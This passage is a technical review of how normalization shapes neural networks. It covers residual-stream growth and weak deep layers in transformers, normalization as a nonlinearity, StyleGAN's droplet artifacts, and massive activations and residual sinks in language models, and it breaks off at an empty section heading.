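Layer normalization divides every signal in a vector by the same number, so a layer's output has less effect after normalization when the rest of the stream is longer. Adding outputs usually makes the stream longer. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) estimates by how much. If $L$ layers write independent random vectors of length 1, the expected squared length of their sum is $L$, since the dot products between different outputs average to zero. The stream's length is then about $\sqrt L$. To overwrite the stream's contents, a later layer must produce an output of about that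 length.

In GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model with 48 blocks, the stream grows faster than this. From block 5 to block 41, its norm increases by about 4.5% per block, or almost fivefold in total. (The start-of-text token follows a different pattern, growing very rapidly in the first blocks.) Independent outputs of equal length would increase the norm less than threefold over the same blocks, and growth would slow to just over 1% per block by block 40. For the norm to grow by 4.5% per block, each block must add a vector about 30% as long as the stream if the vector is perpendicular to it, or 4.5% as long if it points in the same direction.

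The longer input cannot cause the larger outputs directly, because each layer receives a normalized copy. Later layers may have larger weights and therefore write larger outputs for any input. Alternatively, normalization may preserve some property of the stream that raises the output, perhaps the number of features in the vector. For example, ½(−1, 1, −1, 1) and ½(−1, 1, 1, 1) both have length 1, but a layer might detect one feature in the first and two in the second. If each detected feature makes one neuron output 1, the layer's activations have length 1 for the first vector and 1.41 for the second.

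Feeding random vectors of a standard length into each layer helps separate these explanations, because any growth in the outputs must then come from the weights. In GPT-2 XL, the feed-forward outputs for these vectors grow at about the observed rate across blocks 30 to 43. The combined value and output matrices of the attention heads grow at about the same rate as the attention outputs. Both results favour larger weights as the explanation. But random vectors activate about four times as many feed-forward neurons as real ones do, and they produce outputs that are much too large. The number or kind of features in the stream could therefore still contribute to the growth.

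Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The gains are often exempt from this penalty, so Franke and colleagues think they, rather than larger weights, probably produce much of the growth. The gains in Llama 2 7B rise with depth, which fits this idea but doesn't establish what causes the growth.

Growth in the residual stream's norm may help a model discard old information. To erase a signal exactly, a layer would have to add its negative at the right size, but the layer can't tell that size from its normalized input. Larger outputs from later layers make the old signal a smaller part of the total without erasing it. In GPT-2 XL, a signal written at block 5 and left unchanged has about a fifth of its original relative size by block 41. The idea that the norm grows for this purpose is a conjecture, and in some other models the norm falls across some stretches of layers,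 so growth is not the only way to deal with old information.

### Weak layers in deep models

The same growth can leave late layers with little influence. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, removed one layer at a time from Llama 2, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, without retraining them, and tested each altered model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Removing one of the deeper layers often made almost no difference. In BERT-Large, an older post-norm model, removing deep layers did the most damage. Because these models also differ in other ways, Sun and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalized, and found the same contrast.

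They trace the weakness to the derivative of a pre-norm block, which describes how a small change in the block's input changes its output. For a block $x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, the derivative is

$$I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\,\mathrm{LN}(x)}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LN}(x)}{\partial x}.$$

The identity matrix $I$ comes from the stream itself, and the second term comes from the layer. Layer normalization's derivative is proportional to $1/\sigma$, because a small change to a long vector hardly changes its direction. As $\sigma$ grows, the second term shrinks unless the layer's weights grow to match, and the block comes closer to passing on its input unchanged. Sun and colleagues describe the growth in variance as exponential in their abstract, but they prove only that, under certain assumptions about randomness, the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth.

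*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) adds experiments with models of equal width and different depths. The deeper models had higher variance at the last layer, and their layers were less useful on average. They also had more parameters, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of depth.

A layer that adds little to the stream can still matter. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts measured the size of each layer's output relative to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten grade-school maths problems. This relative size stayed fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half barely affected the model's computations for later tokens, but late layers were about as important as early ones for the token being predicted.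 The researchers conclude that the second half mainly refines the current prediction.

The measurements also suggest that layers in much of the first half of the network were removing features, even though normalization hid the features' exact size. The outputs of these layers pointed partly against the existing stream. Around the middle of the network, the outputs began to reinforce the stream instead.

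### Can a different scaling help?

Sun and colleagues' remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalized vector in layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt\ell$. Early in training, this makes the outputs of deeper layers smaller, so the residual stream grows more slowly. The factor is the same for every input, and training could build the same factor into the neighbouring weights, so the method changes how a network trains but not what it can represent.

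Sun and colleagues report lower loss with this method in models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters. Other results suggest that it does not fully fix the weakness of deep layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that models with this scaling used their depth more when layers were also added during training. Srivastava and Kanan trained models with up to 512 layers and found that LayerNorm Scaling did worse with each increase in depth beyond 96 layers. Plain pre-norm kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse at 512, while post-norm training already failed at 192.

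The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the sum of the first $n$ layer outputs by $\sqrt n$. If the outputs are independent and equally large, the stream then stays about the same size at every depth. RMSNorm cancels the division, so apart from epsilon and rounding, each layer receives the same input as it would without it. The division keeps the numbers in a convenient range, but by itself it cannot strengthen a weak layer, because it shrinks the old signals and the new output by the same factor.

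A stronger intervention makes each layer's effect independent of the stream's norm. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* splits the stream into a direction and a separately stored norm. Each layer removes the part of its output that is parallel to the stream, rescales the rest to a standard norm, and multiplies it by a learned strength $\alpha$ and a gate $m$ between 0 and 1. This turns the direction by an angle whose tangent is $\alpha m$, whatever the stream's norm. The stored norm grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2m^2}$ at each layer, and the model uses the final norm to scale its logits.

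The researchers compared this design with ordinary transformers at five depths from 18 to 40 layers, keeping the number of parameters about equal and training every model on 50 billion tokens. The new design had lower training loss at every depth, with the largest gains in the deepest models. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, it raised accuracy from 50.8% to 51.7% with 18 layers and from 51.5% to 53.4% with 40 layers.

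These results fit the idea that hiding the norm makes it harder for layers to write outputs of the right size. They don't test that idea alone, because the design also centres the outputs, removes their parallel part and adds gates. Multiplying each layer's output by the stream's norm and changing nothing else would have been a cleaner test, but it made training unstable. Early in training, the outputs resembled the stream so closely that each layer lengthened it, and the increases compounded across layers.

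### Normalization as a nonlinear function

Several matrices applied in a row, with nothing nonlinear between them, are equivalent to a single matrix. Normalization breaks this equivalence because its divisor depends on the input, so even a network without ordinary neurons can compute nonlinear functions.

The effect is easiest to see in two dimensions. Take points $(x, y)$ on a circle of radius 1, where an earlier normalization might have left them. A linear map can stretch the first coordinate, and a bias can shift it. If the result is then rescaled to length 1, its first coordinate takes these values:

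| Original $x$ | Stretched by a factor of 5 | Shifted by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | −0.94 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Stretching pushes most values towards −1 or 1, which approximates the sign of $x$. If $x$ measured temperature, the result would mostly distinguish hot from cold. Shifting gives both extremes the value 1 and moderate temperatures a lower value, like a rough absolute value. The dip at moderate temperatures is shallow and asymmetric, but the next matrix can magnify it.

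Adding a constant reference component lets normalization compute a symmetrical function of a signal $x$. Rescaling the pair $(x, 1)$ to length 1 turns the constant into $1/\sqrt{x^2+1}$, which is 1 when $x$ is 0 and about 0.32 when $x$ is 3 or −3. The change in the scale factor interferes with signals elsewhere, but here it is the result of the computation.

*On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses such folds to solve XOR, a standard problem that no linear classifier can solve. The points (0, 0) and (1, 1) belong to one class, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the other. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives the first two points a horizontal coordinate of 0 and the other two −0.71 and 0.71. The network then sets every vertical coordinate to 0.5 and rescales each point to length 1. The vertical coordinate becomes 1 for the first class and 0.58 for the second,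 so a threshold separates the classes.

Ni and colleagues repeat this trick to prove that a network of linear layers and layer normalizations, with only three neurons per layer, can reproduce any assignment of labels to $m$ different inputs. They first place the inputs at different points on a line. They then choose two points with the same label, shift the line so that zero is halfway between them, and fold them together as in the XOR example. Each fold takes one normalization, so the number of normalizations grows in proportion to $m$.

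They also show that a network of this width with $L$ normalizations has a VC dimension of at least $L + 2$, which means there is some set of $L + 2$ inputs that it can label in every possible way. Normalizing several groups of coordinates separately makes the nonlinearity stronger, because each group has its own scale factor.

The proof constructs the weights by hand, adding one fold after another to suit the particular inputs. It does not show that training would find these weights or that the resulting network would work on new inputs. Training can find some folds in small experiments, where networks with three neurons per layer and normalization as their only nonlinearity have learned to separate two interlocking spirals. These results do not establish whether large language models use normalization in this way, since their feed-forward layers and attention already supply plenty of nonlinearity.

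### Keys that attention could never select

Giving every vector the same length can also help attention, because when lengths differ, some keys may be impossible to select. A head selects the key with the largest dot product with its query. Suppose the keys are (3, 0), (0, 3), (−3, −3) and (1, 1). The query (1, 1) points in the same direction as the last key but gives it a score of 2, while the first two keys score 3. No query can select (1, 1), because it lies inside the triangle formed by the other three keys. Its score is therefore a weighted average of theirs and can never exceed the highest of them.

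RMSNorm turns the keys into (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41), (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The query (1, 1) now gives the last key a score of 2 and the first two 1.41 each. In any set of different vectors with equal length, each vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any other, so a query equal to one of the keys always gives that key the highest score.

Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, tested this with a four-layer language model whose vectors had only eight coordinates. When they removed the scaling step from layer normalization, 51% of the keys in the first layer and 32% to 37% in the others were impossible to select. With the scaling step, every key could be selected, and the model's loss was lower.

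The advantage probably matters little in large models. Brody and colleagues note that a vector in a high-dimensional space rarely lies inside the region spanned by the others. Their argument also concerns the normalized stream, but an attention head in a large model first maps this stream to a much smaller space, where the keys can again have different lengths. Normalizing the keys after that map makes their lengths equal in the space where the head compares them.

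Brody and colleagues found a use for mean subtraction as well. They trained a one-layer transformer to name the most frequent token in a sequence, which is easier if the model attends equally to all tokens. Subtracting the mean makes every key perpendicular to the all-ones vector, so a query along that vector gives every key the same score, zero. The model learned such queries. Without mean subtraction, it also solved the task but needed three times as many training steps. Brody and colleagues again expect mainly small models to benefit, since larger ones can find other solutions.

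### Learning to ignore size

Losing information about size can help a network with some tasks, such as recognizing objects. A chair is still a chair when all its measurements double. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026), Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues trained small transformers to recognize objects from sets of points in space, using several rescaled copies of each object. The models also recognized objects at larger scales than any in training.

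Layer normalization removes most of the size information from the input to attention, but the residual stream still carries it around the attention layer. In a trained model with two blocks, Santos-Escriche and colleagues found that the second attention layer wrote vectors longer than those already in the stream, so the size-dependent part was only a small share of the total after the addition. This kind of growth weakens late layers in language models, but here it would help the network suppress irrelevant size information.

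A version trained with only attention and layer normalization, without residual connections, also learned to ignore scale. Its remaining errors came from the bias that the model adds when it first converts the points into vectors. That bias acts as a fixed reference, so the object's size still affects the vector's direction.

The simplified model shows that attention and layer normalization are sufficient for learning to ignore scale, but not that they are necessary. Two other kinds of network in the study, DeepSets and PointNet, also learned to ignore scale easily. The long attention outputs in the full transformer fit the proposed mechanism, but Santos-Escriche and colleagues leave it to future work to intervene on them and test whether the model depends on them.

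## How did image generators learn to carry signal strength past normalization?

StyleGAN, Nvidia's generator of realistic faces, was an early suspected case of a network learning to work around normalization. Nearly all its images contained a small blob resembling a water droplet. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) traced the blobs to the generator's normalization and proposed that the droplets carried information the normalization would otherwise erase.

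### Normalizing each feature map

StyleGAN trains a generator, which produces images, against a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real photographs. The generator starts from a learned 4 × 4 grid and enlarges it in steps to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. At each step it computes up to 512 feature maps, each a grid of activations for one feature at every position in the image.

The generator used instance normalization, which standardizes each map separately. For map $c$ and position $p$,

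$$\mathrm{IN}(x)_{c,p} = \frac{x_{c,p}-\mu_c}{\sigma_c},$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of map $c$ over all its positions. In transformers, layer normalization instead takes its statistics over all the coordinates at one position.

The two methods therefore erase different information. Suppose an image has only two positions, and one map holds the values (1, 3) and another (10, 30). Instance normalization turns both maps into (−1, 1), losing the tenfold difference in strength between them. Layer normalization would turn the pairs at each position, (1, 10) and (3, 30), into (−1, 1), which erases the fact that the second position was three times stronger.

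After normalizing, StyleGAN multiplies each map by a gain and adds a bias. Unlike the gains in a language model, these vary from image to image, because the generator computes them from a vector $w$ that determines most of the image's content. Each gain is a weighted sum of the entries of $w$ plus a constant. The gains could in principle restore the maps' relative strengths, but because the generator computes them without using the maps, they can't adjust to how strong each map was before normalization.

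### A blob in every map

The droplets first appear at a resolution of about 64 × 64 and grow stronger at each higher resolution. Karras and colleagues found them in every feature map from that resolution onwards, even when the finished image showed no obvious blemish. This was puzzling because the discriminator should have learned to recognize such a regular flaw, and training should then have removed it.

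Their explanation is that the generator benefits from the droplet. A strong spike dominates the map's standard deviation, so its height determines how much normalization shrinks everything else. A 64 × 64 map has 4,096 positions. If the ordinary activations have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, adding a spike of 640 raises the variance by about $640^2/4096 = 100$. The standard deviation is then about 10, and normalization divides the activations at all other positions by about 10.

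| Height of the spike | Standard deviation of the map | Size of ordinary activations after normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 640 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 6,400 | 100 | 0.01 |

The generator can set the strength of the rest of the map by changing the spike's height. A spike can only weaken the rest, but the gain can then strengthen it.

A spike of constant height would also be useful as a reference component. Suppose two maps each contain a spike of 640, and their ordinary activations have standard deviations of 1 and 3. Normalization changes these standard deviations to 0.10 and 0.29, which nearly preserves their ratio. Without the spikes, both would become 1.

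Karras and colleagues write, figuratively, that the generator does this "intentionally". The testable claim is that training favoured the spikes because control over signal strength improved the images more than the blobs harmed them.

### Taking the normalization away

When Karras and colleagues removed the normalization step from the generator, the droplets disappeared. Image quality improved slightly, but users lost some control over the images. StyleGAN can mix styles by giving different layers different vectors $w$, for example to combine one face's shape with another's colouring. A style can amplify some feature maps tenfold or more, and later layers can't process the result properly unless something counteracts the amplification.

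The researchers therefore designed a replacement, weight demodulation, which divides by the standard deviation a map would be expected to have instead of the one it actually has. Let $w_{ijk}$ be the weights of a convolution, with $i$ numbering the input maps, $j$ the output maps and $k$ the positions in the small window that the convolution reads. The style scales input map $i$ by $s_i$, which is equivalent to using the weights $w'_{ijk} = s_i w_{ijk}$. If the inputs are independent and have standard deviation 1, output map $j$ has standard deviation

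$$\sigma_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i,k} (w'_{ijk})^2}.$$

Dividing the weights by $\sigma_j$ brings the expected standard deviation back to 1. For example, if an output map combines two input maps with weights 0.6 and 0.8, and the style amplifies the second input tenfold, the weights become 0.6 and 8. Dividing them by their norm of 8.02 gives 0.07 and 1.00.

The divisor depends only on the weights and the style. A spike of 640 in an input map doesn't change it, so a spike no longer lets the generator control the other positions. A map that is stronger than expected stays stronger, because nothing measures its actual strength.

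The droplets disappeared with this design too. On faces, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, barely changed, from 4.40 to 4.39. On cars, it improved from 3.27 to 3.04.

This experiment shows that the droplets depend on instance normalization, but not that they serve a purpose, since they would also disappear if they were only a harmful side effect of normalization.

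### Were the droplets an accident?

Tan, Wen and Yang (2021) argue in *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* that the droplets serve no purpose. In their account, with hundreds of maps per layer, some map is likely to contain a few unusually large values by chance, particularly in the background, where training constrains the generator less. Later layers pass these values on, and instance normalization amplifies them.

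The amplification follows from the formula for instance normalization. If a share $\alpha$ of a map's positions has the same high value and the rest are near zero, the high value becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}},$$

whatever it was before. Four active positions in a 32 × 32 map come out at about 16, while a facial feature that covers a fifth of the map comes out at 2. Suppose the four positions originally had a value of 0.1 and the facial feature a value of 5. The spot was 50 times weaker than the feature before normalization, and it is 8 times stronger afterwards. Normalization can't make a spot stand out more within its own map, because it divides the whole map by one number. But the next convolution adds different maps together, and there the spot can dominate.

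Tan and colleagues supported this account with several experiments. StyleGAN adds random noise after each convolution. When they generated the same face with different noise, the face hardly changed but the droplet moved. They also trained a generator without noise and switched off the unit in its 8 × 8 layer that was most active at the droplet's location. The droplet moved, and switching off the most active unit at the new location moved it again. In the 128 × 128 layer, switching off units changed only the droplet's colour or texture, so earlier layers evidently determine its position.

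Tan and colleagues looked for the component that caused the droplets by training versions of StyleGAN that each undid one of its differences from an earlier generator. Droplets still appeared when they removed the noise, the network that computes $w$, or the style's gains and biases. The droplets disappeared only when they replaced instance normalization with pixel normalization, which is RMSNorm without a gain, applied separately to each position. This made the faces worse, so they proposed a learned mixture of the two normalizations, which removed the droplets with less loss of quality. After training, the early layers relied more on instance normalization and the later layers mostly on pixel normalization.

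### Which observations separate the two accounts?

Most of these results fit both explanations. Pixel normalization prevents a spike from affecting the scale at other positions, so a generator that used spikes for this purpose would have no reason to keep them. It also shrinks any position with unusually large activations, so it would suppress accidental spots too. The droplet's movement doesn't distinguish between the explanations either. A map's standard deviation doesn't depend on where the spike is, so a generator that needed a spike could put it anywhere in the background.

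Droplets also appeared in the generator trained without random noise. This counts against part of the rival account, in which Tan and colleagues conclude that noise triggers the droplets. Noise can influence where a droplet forms, but it isn't necessary for one to form. The large values could still have started by chance in some other way, such as from the random starting weights.

The best evidence that the generator uses the droplets is that Karras and colleagues report severe corruption in the rare images without one, perhaps 0.1% of the total by their estimate. If the droplet were only a blemish, these images should look better than the rest. In the example they show, the maps look normal at 64 × 64, but no droplet forms at 128 × 128. The facial features are then too strong after normalization, as expected when no spike enlarges the divisor. At 256 × 256 the activations overshoot, and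 several spurious droplets follow.

This shows that later layers depend on the droplet, but not that training produced it to carry signal strength past normalization. Those layers almost always received maps with a droplet during training, so they would have adapted to the smaller activations even if the droplet had begun as an accident. The failures are also rare and spontaneous, so whatever prevented the droplet from forming might have damaged the image in other ways.

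A more direct test would be to erase the droplet from a trained generator's maps while keeping each map's original divisor. If the image stayed intact with the original divisor but broke when the divisor was recomputed without the droplet, the droplet's role would be to set the scale. Neither paper reports this test. The two accounts are compatible, since the first spikes could have arisen by chance and training could have kept them because they were useful.

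### Similar spots in other generators

Hong, Barnhart and colleagues (2020), in *Low Distortion Block-Resampling with Spatially Stochastic Networks*, found the same droplets in SPADE, which generates images from a layout. SPADE also standardizes each map, though it pools the statistics over a batch of images. The researchers extended weight demodulation to styles that vary across the image, and the droplets disappeared. *CM-GAN* (2022), a system for filling in missing parts of images, adopted demodulation because of the original explanation.

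Newer image generators often work on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder network turns into pixels. These decoders commonly use group normalization, and several have developed similar spots. In *LiteVAE*, Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues (2024) saw areas of much stronger activation in a decoder's feature maps. Replacing group normalization with a form of demodulation evened out the activations and improved the FID of reconstructed images from 1.01 to 0.97.

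Other fixes removed similar artifacts while leaving normalization in place, so a successful fix is weaker evidence of what caused the artifact. *VIVAT* (Novitskiy, Vasilev et al., 2025) removed droplets from a decoder by using a different normalization layer that also lets neighbouring parts of the image interact. Meta's researchers removed bright spots in *Movie Gen* (2024), a set of video generators, by penalizing extreme values in the compressed image during training. They suspected that the model was using those values to store information about the whole picture rather than to control the scale. A bright spot alone is therefore poor evidence that a model is working around normalization.

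### The same idea with layer normalization

Transformers that restore damaged or low-resolution images are a closer parallel to language models. Lee, Hyun and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Training Dynamics of Image Restoration Transformers*, found that the squared size of the activations in these models grew to as much as a million during training, with the extreme values concentrated in a few coordinates. They propose that these values let the models work around layer normalization, which erases differences in strength between positions. If every position carries the same huge values, normalization scales all positions by nearly the same factor, which preserves those differences.

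The extreme values occur where they can control the divisor, which fits this idea. Instance normalization computes its statistics over positions, and StyleGAN's spike occupies one small area in all the maps. Layer normalization computes them over coordinates, and the restoration models' extreme values occupy a few coordinates.

Lee and colleagues also trained the same restoration model with different normalizations. The activations grew enormously with layer normalization and RMSNorm, which treat each position separately. They stayed moderate with instance normalization, batch normalization and a new method that uses one mean and one standard deviation for the whole image. Instance normalization apparently caused the spikes in StyleGAN but caused no such growth here. The reason may be that the two models need different information, since instance normalization preserves the contrasts between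 positions that restoration requires.

Restoring the lost signal size also improved accuracy. When Lee and colleagues kept layer normalization but multiplied each layer's output by the standard deviation that normalization had removed, accuracy on a test set of city photographs rose from 26.88 to 27.34 decibels. Using whole-image statistics as well raised it to 27.58. In 16-bit arithmetic, the largest activations in the model with ordinary layer normalization overflowed and its score fell to 7.46, while the model with the new method lost no accuracy.

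These comparisons show that the erased information is useful for restoration and that the extreme values depend on the kind of normalization. But the models were trained separately, and changing the normalization also changes how a model trains, so the comparisons don't establish what the extreme values do inside any one model. The same question arises for the very large activations in language models.

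## Do language models use very large activations to control normalization?

Most large language models contain a few activations that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Engineers would like to remove them, because a number format with few bits that covers such extremes can represent the other values only coarsely. But removing them from a trained model often ruins it, which suggests that the model depends on them. One explanation is that they control the scale factor of normalization, as the spikes in StyleGAN may have done.

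### Attention sinks, massive activations and residual sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives much of the attention regardless of its meaning. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head has to distribute all its attention even when no token is relevant. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026) describes sinks as tokens that receive very high attention but carry little information. They are usually the first token in language models and often patches of plain background in image models. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma et al., 2024) reports that the first token receives 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium. Sink tokens tend to have small value vectors, so a head that attends to one adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

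A massive activation is an extreme value in a few coordinates of a few tokens. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, one of Alibaba's models, coordinates 1423 and 1806 of the first token exceed 1,000. In Mistral-7B, according to *House of Cards* (2024), massive activations appear at the special start marker if the text begins with one, and otherwise at the first full stop.

A residual sink is a fixed coordinate that is unusually large for most tokens. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, introduced the term and compared four models:

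| Model | Attention sink | Massive activations | Residual sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Yes | Yes | Yes, coordinate 1423 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Weak | No | Yes, coordinate 1572 |
| GPT-OSS | Not on real tokens | No | Yes |

Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, which multiplies attention outputs by learned numbers between 0 and 1, so a head can reduce its output to near zero without a sink. OpenAI's GPT-OSS builds a learned sink into the softmax. Neither model has massive activations, and the largest activation in Qwen3-Next is only 38.5, yet both have residual sinks. Residual sinks also persisted when Qiu and colleagues trained a model with linear attention, which has no softmax. Explaining residual sinks therefore requires something beyond attention, and Qiu and colleagues propose RMSNorm.

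### How one large coordinate can shrink the others

A very large coordinate, or outlier, raises the root mean square, so RMSNorm makes all the other coordinates smaller. If the outlier has a tiny gain, it nearly vanishes too, and the next layer receives a smaller vector. Qiu and colleagues call this outlier-driven rescaling and give a bound on its strength.

Let $x$ be a vector with $d$ coordinates and one outlier, $x_k$. Write $r = |x_k|/\|x\|$ for the outlier's share of the norm. Let $G$ be the largest gain in absolute value, and suppose the outlier's gain is at most $\epsilon G$. (Here $\epsilon$ is a ratio of gains, not the small constant in the normalization formula, which we leave out.) RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by $g_i\sqrt d/\|x\|$, so the mean square of the output is

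$$\frac1d\sum_i g_i^2\,\frac{d\,x_i^2}{\|x\|^2} = g_k^2\,r^2 + \sum_{i\ne k} g_i^2\,\frac{x_i^2}{\|x\|^2}.$$

The outlier's term is at most $\epsilon^2G^2r^2$. The other coordinates make up a share $1-r^2$ of the squared length, so together they contribute at most $G^2(1-r^2)$. Taking the square root gives

$$\mathrm{RMS}(\text{output}) \le G\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2r^2}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.004$ and $G = 1$, an outlier with $r = 0.9$ limits the output to $\sqrt{0.19 + 0.00001} \approx 0.436$. At $r = 0.99$ the limit is $\sqrt{0.0199 + 0.00002} \approx 0.141$, about a third as large. If a vector has 2,048 coordinates and the ordinary ones have a typical size of 1, the outlier must be about 93 to reach $r = 0.9$ and about 318 to reach $r = 0.99$.

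The small gain is essential. With $\epsilon = 1$, the square root equals 1 for every $r$, because the outlier takes up the length that the other coordinates lose. The formula gives the output's exact size when the outlier's gain is $\epsilon G$ and all the other gains are equal.

A network could use an outlier coordinate in two ways. If earlier layers change the outlier from token to token, they can strengthen or weaken everything the next layer reads. If the outlier stays constant, it acts as a reference component, and the size of the other coordinates still affects the normalized output. In the example with an outlier of 318, doubling all the ordinary coordinates raises the output from 0.141 to about 0.27, whereas without the outlier the output would not change. If neither the outlier nor the size of the other coordinates varies, the outlier only multiplies the content by a fixed number,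 and the gains could do that on their own. Qiu and colleagues observe that residual sinks are not tied to particular inputs, which fits a reference component better than an outlier that changes with each token, but they don't test the two uses separately.

In a trained model with 24.6 billion parameters, the gains had the pattern that the bound requires. Most stayed close to 1, but the gain for coordinate 304, the residual sink, fell as low as 0.004. This is limited evidence that the model used the coordinate to control normalization, because training would also lower the gain on a large coordinate that served no purpose.

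The pattern is also much weaker in at least one other model. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model in which the gain on the largest coordinate fell only to 0.69, about 0.55 times the median of roughly 1.25. Even an enormous outlier could therefore reduce the output by only about half.

### Testing the idea by changing the architecture

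Qiu and colleagues trained many versions of a 2-billion-parameter model, each on 120 billion tokens. The table gives the largest activation and the final loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A loss increase of 0.01 raises perplexity, another common measure of prediction error, by about 1%.

| Version | Largest activation | Final loss | Difference from its baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
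| **Ordinary attention (baseline)** | 6,000 | 1.964 | |
| Activations clipped at 10 or 100 | – | diverged | |
| Activations clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 | +0.006 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 | +0.252 |
| **Gated attention (baseline)** | 2,800 | 1.957 | |
| Activations clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 | +0.003 |
| Activations clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 | +0.001 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 32 | 2.041 | +0.084 |
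| DynamicTanh with a gate | 53 | 1.969 | +0.012 |
| PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 | −0.003 |
| GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 | −0.006 |

Clipping replaces any activation above a threshold with the threshold itself. It removes extreme values while keeping normalization, but it affects both massive activations and residual sinks. With ordinary attention, training diverged at thresholds of 100 or less. With gated attention, which already removes most massive activations, the model trained even at a threshold of 10, and its loss rose by only 0.003. The instability therefore seems to come mainly from disturbing massive activations and attention sinks. Residual sinks reduce loss by a few thousandths at most, and confirming such a small effect would require repeated training runs. A threshold of 10 may also clip ordinary activations.

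Replacing RMSNorm with DynamicTanh tests the opposite change. DynamicTanh replaces each coordinate $x_i$ with $\tanh(\alpha x_i)$, a curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and then applies a gain and a bias. It transforms each coordinate separately, so an outlier can't rescale the others. The large activations disappeared, as the hypothesis predicts, but the loss rose sharply. That rise could have other causes, because without RMSNorm the model trained only at a much lower learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The model diverged at the baseline's rate of 0.0043, and with ordinary attention it converged only at 0.0005.

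PreAffine multiplies each coordinate by a learned number before RMSNorm:

$$\mathrm{PreAffine}(x) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\lambda\odot x).$$

This lets a model move the outlier from the stream into its weights. A coordinate of 100 that $\lambda$ multiplies by 7 has the same effect on the scale factor as a coordinate of 700. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640, and the loss improved slightly. In one trained model, coordinate 1326 had a multiplier of 7.19 before normalization and a gain of 0.06 after it, so the model enlarged the coordinate just before the division and suppressed it just afterwards. This is hard to explain if large coordinates are only an accident of how values build up in the stream, and it is the most specific evidence for rescaling in these experiments.

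GatedNorm gives the model another way to adjust the strength of a normalized vector $y$:

$$y' = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{swish}(W_1y)\big)\odot y.$$

The sigmoid function produces a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate, and swish is a smooth nonlinear function. $W_1$ reduces the vector to 16 numbers, so all the gates add only 3.7 million parameters. With the gates, the largest activation fell to 430 and the loss fell by 0.006. The gains also became more even, and the most extreme was 0.73 instead of 0.004.

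The gate takes the normalized vector as its input, so it can't recover a size that normalization has erased. It does let the strength of the output depend on the vector's direction. The results therefore suggest that outliers help models control the strength of a layer's input, but not necessarily that they help models preserve the original vector's size.

When Qiu and colleagues used a gate with a single number for the whole vector instead of one per coordinate, residual sinks shrank about as much, but the loss stayed close to the baseline. This supports the interpretation, because control over the vector's overall strength is apparently enough to make most of the outliers unnecessary. The per-coordinate gate probably improves the loss because it gives finer control.

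Another test changes the feed-forward layers rather than the normalization. Their usual activation function, SwiGLU, can produce very large values, and replacing it with a version that uses a sigmoid makes such values harder to produce. With ordinary attention, the change lowered the largest activation from 6,000 to 1,300 and raised the loss by 0.011. It lowered the loss by 0.002 with gated attention, and by 0.003 with both gated attention and GatedNorm. Limiting outliers therefore raised the loss only in the model without these gates.

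GatedNorm also helped larger models with 24.6 billion parameters and gated attention, raising their average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8. When the researchers stored weights and activations in 4 bits, the scores were 50.9 without GatedNorm and 53.4 with it. PreAffine scored 53.0 at full precision but only 49.8 in 4 bits, perhaps because large values still occur inside its normalization.

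All these comparisons are between separately trained models, so they show which designs produce outliers but not what a particular residual sink does inside a trained model. Qiu and colleagues also do not explain why training needs this kind of rescaling.

### How massive activations appear and disappear

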